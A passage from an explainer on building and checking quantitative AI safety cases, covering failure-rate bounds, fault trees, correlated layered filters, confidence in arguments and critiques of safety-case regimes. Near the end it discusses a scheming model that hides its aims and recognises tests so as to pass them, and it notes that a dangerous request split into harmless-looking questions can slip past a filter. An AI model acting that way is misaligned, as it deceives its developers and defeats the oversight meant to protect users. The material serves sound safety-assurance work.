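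Readers can also make the opposite mistake and treat an upper bound as a measured failure rate. A bound of 22.6% doesn't mean that a judge gets 22.6% of answers wrong. If one company publishes that bound and its competitor publishes nothing, the more open company may look less safe.

Publishing bounds could also encourage companies to improve them even when doing so makes the system worse. On BeaverTails, the LoRA-GT judges had error rates 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points higher than those of the ordinary LoRA judges, whose bounds were trivial. A company that chose its judge by the published bound would therefore choose a less accurate one.

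If companies publish only the bounds that meet their targets, outsiders can't tell how many attempts failed. Publishing the failures also lets people see progress. The first informative bounds for language models were for models that wrote ungrammatical text, and within about three years researchers had bounds within 11 points of the measured accuracy of a useful model. Lamb and colleagues reported that ordinary LoRA gave a trivial bound in all 40 combinations of model, dataset and error measure, which may save other developers from repeating the attempt.

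Wadhwa and colleagues suggest that model cards, which developers publish to describe their models, could include the certified share of risky prompts for each judge and set of prompts. Prospective users could then recompute the figure for the requests they expect. This would be useful even if the figure were bad, because they would know which requests needed another safeguard.

The case for publishing weak bounds is stronger than the case against, provided the company publishes the whole form and not just the number. False reassurance comes mostly from words like "certified", which the company can avoid for any bound given no credit. The form does less to discourage the company from choosing a worse system with a better bound, so reviewers also need ordinary test results for each system the company considered.

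### Lower bounds on harm

A weak upper bound on harm leaves a safety claim undecided, but a lower bound on harm can refute it. *Lumos* reports two equally wide ranges for the rate of safe answers. If a developer requires a safe answer at least 90% of the time, the range of 79% to 100% doesn't settle whether the model meets the requirement, while the range of 0% to 21% shows that it fails.

The company's claim concerns an average over many requests, so a failure on one request counts only in proportion to how often customers send it. Suppose a particular wording always gets past the filter and makes up 1 in 20 dangerous requests. A search like BEAVER's or that of Nazeri and colleagues then proves that the model gives a harmful answer to it at least 1% of the time. Even if every other request is safe, the overall rate of harmful answers is at least

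1/20 × 1/100 = 1 in 2,000 dangerous requests.

That is at least 1.5 harmful answers a month, so the claim of no more than one is false. The search left most possible answers unexplored, but those could only add to the total. More tests that found no harmful answers would not make the claim true.

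## Combining the evidence and deciding on deployment

The company's 12,100 clean tests support the claim, with 95% confidence, that the filter misses at most 1 request in 3,000. But the people deciding on the launch need to know how much harm the whole assistant is likely to cause.

### From a component to the system

*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2022) provides templates for deriving component requirements from the top claim that the system is acceptably safe. The writer of the safety case replaces that claim with a list of safety requirements, and argues separately that a system that meets them all is safe enough. The writer then divides each numerical requirement among the components. One result might be a limit on how often a classifier may give the wrong label.

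A team finds the requirements by applying guide words such as "no", "too much" and "too little" to each function of the system. "No blocking" leads to the hazard the company has been testing for, but "too much blocking" leads to one it has overlooked, because the filter might refuse to help someone whose child has just swallowed bleach. The company's claim doesn't cover that harm, and a limit on missed requests doesn't measure it.

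The team then draws a fault tree, a diagram of the component failures that together produce each hazard. A dangerous request produces a harmful answer only if a customer sends it, the filter misses it and the model answers it. The expected number in 30 days is

30 million × 1/10,000 × 1/3,000 × 1 = 1.

For the last factor, the company cautiously assumes that the model answers every dangerous request that gets past the filter. Each factor is a rate among the cases left by the previous factors, so the company can multiply them without assuming independence. Ordinary requests form a second branch of the tree and need their own argument.

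For the component's limit, Dong and colleagues combine robustness tests with an estimate of how common each kind of input is. They demonstrate the method on a challenge set by Siemens Mobility, in which a classifier labels points in a square with sides of length 1. If the points stood for traffic lights, labelling a red one green would be a dangerous mistake. In the data, points with different labels are always at least 0.004013 apart. Dong and colleagues therefore divide the square into 62,500 cells with sides of 0.004, and assume that each cell has only one correct label. They estimate what share of inputs falls in each cell and how often the classifier fails there, then add up

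(share of inputs in the cell) × (failure rate in the cell).

Suppose 99% of inputs fall in cells where the classifier fails one time in 10,000, and 1% fall in cells where it fails one time in five. The overall failure rate is about 0.21%, and nearly all of it comes from the rare cells. A developer can use this breakdown to see where to improve the classifier, which a simple count of failures might not show.

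The method has two weaknesses as a source of upper bounds. First, in cells without data, the classifier's own majority vote decides which label is correct, so a classifier that mislabels an entire cell gets a perfect score there. Second, the upper bound is the estimate plus a multiple of its standard error, and both are zero if no sampled point fails. For a component that rarely fails, the exact binomial bound is safer.

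The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of input values. For images, Dong and colleagues estimate how common each kind of image is from a compressed representation and test only a sample of cells.

Limits on separate components may also fail to cover harm that arises from how the components interact. *Safety Cases* (2024) recommends assessing each subsystem alone and then looking for ways in which subsystems could cause harm together. For example, a customer might split a dangerous request into five harmless-looking questions. A filter that judges one message at a time would be right to pass each question, and the model would be right to answer it, but the five answers together could be dangerous.

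### When the bound itself may be wrong

Suppose an assessor is 95% sure that the filter misses at most 1 in 3,000 dangerous requests. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, worked out how likely a failure on the next request could then be. Let *p* be the limit and *x* the assessor's doubt about it. With probability 1 − *x* the limit is true, and the failure rate is at worst exactly *p*. With probability *x* the limit is false. The assessor has not specified how false, so the filter might miss every request. In the worst case, the chance of a failure is

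(1 − *x*) × *p* + *x* × 1 = *x* + *p* − *xp*.

With *x* = 0.05 and *p* = 1/3,000, this is about 5%, or 151 times the target. Over a month with 3,000 dangerous requests, the expected number of harmful answers rises from 1 to 151, because the worst case includes a 5% chance that all 3,000 answers are harmful. A better filter would barely help, since almost all of the 5% comes from *x*. To keep the worst case at 1 in 3,000, the assessor would have to be more than 99.97% sure that the limit holds.

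The rule takes the assessor's own degree of belief as its input. The 95% in a binomial bound is a confidence level, not a degree of belief, so the assessor has to decide whether to adopt it as one.

If the only doubt is whether the company was lucky with its sample, the worst case is much too pessimistic. A filter that missed even 1 request in 100 would have almost no chance of passing 12,100 tests. If the assessor starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely, and the reviewers catch every harmful answer, the chance of a failure on the next request is about 1 in 12,100.

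It is reasonable to assume the worst case if the tests may be faulty. For example, Zhang and colleagues' automated check flagged none of the defects that people found. If the company's tests have a similar fault, it could have seen 12,100 clean results from a filter that blocks nothing.

A small independent test can remove most of this doubt. Suppose an outside reviewer sends 100 new dangerous requests through the live system, has different people judge the answers and finds no failures. A filter that blocks nothing could not have passed. The worst case consistent with the assessor's original belief falls from 1 in 20 to about 1 in 1,900. After 1,000 requests with no failures, it would be about 1 in 2,800. It can never fall below 1 in 3,000, because the worst case also assumes that whenever the limit holds, the filter only just meets it. The outside test must not reuse the company's requests,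 judges or software, or it could repeat the company's mistake.

Monitoring also reduces the possible damage. If reviewers noticed within a day that the filter was blocking nothing, about 100 harmful answers would get out instead of 3,000. The expected number for the month would fall from 151 to about 6.

### Layered safeguards

The company could add a second filter that screens the model's answers. Suppose the first filter misses 1 dangerous request in 3,000 and the second misses 1 harmful answer in 100. The company can multiply these rates to conclude that 1 dangerous request in 300,000 gets past both filters only if their failures are independent. Without this assumption, the rate could be anywhere from zero to 1 in 3,000. At the upper end, the second filter misses everything that the first one misses, so it adds no protection.

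In general, if the layers' failure rates are *a* and *b*, the rate at which both fail lies between

max(0, *a* + *b* − 1) and min(*a*, *b*).

Two layers' failures can be correlated even if neither layer affects the other. Suppose 2% of dangerous requests are hard to recognise because customers present them as fiction. Each of two filters misses half of these, independently of the other, and catches all the rest. Each filter then misses 1 dangerous request in 100 overall, and multiplying the two rates suggests that 1 in 10,000 gets past both. But a quarter of the hard requests get past both filters, so the true rate is 0.5%, or 1 in 200.

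The company should therefore measure how often the second filter fails on requests that got past the first. Its random tests produced no such requests, but attack testers can look for some. If they find 59 unrelated ways past the first filter and the second catches the harmful answer every time, the company can say with 95% confidence that the second misses at most 1 in 20 such cases. The combined limit is then 1 in 60,000, with at least 90% confidence rather than 95% because either of the two limits could be wrong. The result also depends on the testers' methods resembling the ones customers will find.

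Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, consider a system whose layers must all work, using the example of a care-home robot controlled by a language model. One layer checks that the robot's plan follows its instructions and the rules, another that its surroundings are a kind it is certified for, and a third that its movements are safe. The paper gives these layers illustrative success rates of 95%, 90% and 92%.

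Bensalem and colleagues expect failures to coincide if the same language model underlies several layers, and they say that assuming independence is then pessimistic. This is correct for the robot, because something goes wrong less often when failures overlap. The same assumption is optimistic for two filters that back each other up.

| How the failures are related | Robot: all three layers work | Assistant: both filters fail |
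|---|---|---|
| Independent | 78.7% | 1 in 300,000 |
| Overlap as much as possible | 90% | 1 in 3,000 |
| Overlap as little as possible | 77% | 0 |

If the company applied the remark about the robot to its filters, it would treat 1 in 300,000 as a cautious figure, although the true rate could be 100 times higher. Using a different language model for each filter might help, but Bensalem and colleagues note that leading models share much of their training data.

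The paper also contains a mistake that would matter in a safety case. It gives a formula meant to raise the 77% lower limit by using the rate at which each pair of layers fails together. With a rate of 2% per pair, the formula gives 83%, but the paper's exact calculation from the same figures gives 82.6%, and a lower limit cannot be higher than the exact value. The formula is really an upper limit, because it leaves out the correction for occasions when all three layers fail. The paper calls it valid for pair rates of up to 7.7%, at which the formula would give a safety rate of 100% even though one layer fails 10% of the time. A company that knows only the three success rates should use the 77%.

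### Putting a probability on the whole argument

The safety case holds only if several claims are all true, and the filter's limit is one of them. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to calculate how confident a reader should be in a whole argument of this kind. They used Assurance 2.0 and a published template for arguing that a model cannot help with serious cyberattacks.

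They worked through a small part of the case, the claim that the developer would detect a new type of attack and take the AI offline within seven days. This claim depends on three others: that the developer would detect the attack within one day, revise the safety case within another five and switch off the system within one more. The argument has seven parts, counting the assumptions that connect these claims to each other and to their evidence.

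They combined the parts in two ways. The product method multiplies the confidence levels of all the parts. The sum-of-doubts method adds up the doubts and subtracts the total from 100%. With made-up confidence levels, including 60%, 90% and 80% for the evidence behind the three claims, the product was 20%. The doubts added up to more than 100%, so the second method gave zero. Reaching 95% overall by either method would require about 99.3% confidence in each of the seven parts. A full safety case might have 70 parts, and with 99.3% confidence in each, the product would be only about 60%.

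Only the product method assumes that the parts are independent, although Barrett and colleagues say both methods do. The chance that at least one part is wrong cannot exceed the sum of the doubts, however the parts are related, so sum-of-doubts is the safer method for a company that cannot show independence.

With both methods, if a writer splits a vague claim into five precise ones and admits a little doubt about each, the calculated confidence can fall even though the more thorough argument is better. Assurance 2.0 allows the assessor to adjust the result by hand, but the adjustment is subjective.

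Good numbers to put in are also hard to find. Barrett and colleagues asked 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI language model, to play experts such as economists and policy analysts. The copies gave estimates, then revised them after receiving each other's answers, for up to five rounds. On 100 forecasting questions with known outcomes, their probabilities matched how often the events happened more closely than the forecasts on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did. The copies then assessed eight objections to the cyberattack case. They gave seven of them a 62% to 73% chance of being right, and the eighth, that a model might scheme to avoid the effects of further training, a 19% chance.

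Barrett and colleagues repeated this ten times and the answers varied by only a few percentage points, which they consider a strength of the method. But copies of one model are likely to share its mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that the estimates are right. Good results on general forecasting questions also don't show that the model can judge objections to a safety case.

Many practitioners distrust such calculations. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 viewed quantitative methods negatively and one viewed them positively. Bloomfield and Rushby, who developed Assurance 2.0, say that the absolute figures mean little and recommend using them for comparisons, such as deciding which doubt to work on first.

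The company can use its own figures in this way. The doubts in the table are invented, apart from the 5% for the filter.

| Claim | Doubt |
|---|---|
| The filter misses at most 1 in 3,000 dangerous requests like those in the tests | 5% |
| At most 1 request in 10,000 is dangerous | 5% |
| Ordinary requests add no seriously harmful answers | 2% |
| Customers' dangerous requests resemble the tests for 30 days | 10% |
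| **Total** | **22%** |

The company can therefore be at least 78% confident in its claim, not 95%. Halving the doubt about customers' requests would raise this figure as much as removing all doubt about the filter, so the company should study its customers before it runs more tests. To decide whether to launch, the company also has to consider how bad each error could be, because a false claim might result in two harmful answers a month or thousands.

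### When to rely on a certificate

A certificate can play one of three roles in a safety case. A reviewer can find out which by removing the certificate and checking whether the claim still has enough support.

| Role | Conditions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **The claim depends on it** | It covers the deployed system, the failure named in the claim and the requests customers send. It meets the target, its assumptions have their own evidence, and an outsider has checked it. | The limit from 12,100 clean tests of the filter |
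| **It adds support** | It is true and relevant, but it covers only part of the system or small changes to a request, or it misses the target. | The proof about the filter's small classifier |
| **It gets no credit** | It is trivial, describes a different system, rests on an assumption that has failed, or nobody outside the company can check it. | The automated judge's error limit of 100% |

A bound that misses its target can still justify a smaller launch. With only 4,000 clean tests, the company could support a limit of about three harmful answers a month at full traffic. At a third of that traffic, the limit would be about one. The company could finish the tests while serving those customers and then admit the rest. This works only if the share of dangerous requests stays the same, so the company should choose the customers at random. Early volunteers may include more people who want to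 test the model's safeguards.

An independent reviewer should redo these parts of the case:

- Recalculate each bound from the raw counts, including abandoned runs.
- Convert the failure rate into a monthly number of harmful answers, and check the units at each step.
- Work through one small example of each proof or smoothing certificate by hand.
- Check that the deployed files match the ones the company tested.
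- Run at least 100 new requests through the finished product, with different judges.
- Replace every product of failure rates with the full range, unless the company has measured how often the layers fail together.

The reviewer should also be able to recommend against launch, and the company should publish its reply if it disagrees, because otherwise a failed check might have no effect on the decision.

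### Whether anyone can write a convincing case

These rules suit a product whose failures are visible and whose individual mistakes do limited harm. Two articles from November 2026 question whether safety cases can work for more dangerous models.

*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026), published by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, considers a rule under which a company must halt development if outside auditors find its safety case unconvincing. Westover argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would therefore have to rely on unprincipled judgements while under heavy pressure to let progress continue, and he expects them to give dangerous models a stamp of approval. He also points out that someone could steal a model the company never deploys, and that a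 rule about deployment may take effect too late to prevent harm.

One reply is that if the company cannot make a convincing case, the auditors should reject it and the launch should not go ahead, even if no company could meet the requirement. This answers the argument about theory but not the argument about pressure. It works only if the auditors don't depend on the company for money or future work, and if someone will back them when they refuse. The recalculations above would help them justify a refusal, but only for the parts of a case that depend on numbers.

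*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) offers a partial reply to the claim about theory. In debate, AI systems argue against each other so that a person can judge answers that would be too hard to check unaided. The argument depends on four claims: the system has become good at debate, good debating implies that it is mostly honest, it will not become much less honest during deployment, and the deployment can tolerate some errors. A bound on the failure rate could help support the last claim. The sketch also lists open research problems and says the argument could become compelling if researchers solve them. This is consistent with Westover's view that no convincing case exists yet.

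*AI companies are unlikely to make high assurance safety* considers a case in which favourable evidence has reduced the probability that a model is scheming (hiding its real aims from its developers) to about 3%. To reduce it to 0.25%, the developer would need further evidence that is 13 times as likely if the model is safe as if it is scheming. A test that every safe model passes would provide this evidence only if it caught at least 92% of scheming models, letting through at most 1 in 13. A scheming model that recognises tests might pass nearly all of them. Thousands of passed tests would then barely change the probability of scheming, even if they put a tight bound on ordinary failures.

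*Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) raises a more basic difficulty. Safety engineers usually consider intended use, not attacks. They begin by drawing a boundary around the system and stating the conditions in which it will operate. Long, a doctoral student in the safety assurance community at the University of York, argues that applying these steps to a highly capable AI system immediately raises unsolved scientific problems. He identifies them with the problems of agent foundations, the study of the basic theory of intelligent agents.

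The first step is manageable for the assistant, since the company can put the model, the filter and the website inside the boundary and leave the customers outside. It would be harder for an agent that writes its own software and delegates work to other AI systems, because it might be unclear which of these belong to the system, and the agent could change its own operating conditions.

Feakins and colleagues provide the best reply to Long. Developers can already do the work that Feakins and colleagues accuse them of leaving out, such as a systematic search for hazards from the start of development. This work requires no theory of agency, and it would improve the systems even if the final argument remained incomplete. But it would not show that a model is honest when nobody is testing it. If a company's claim depends on that honesty and its only evidence is that the model passed its tests,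 the reviewer should reject the case.
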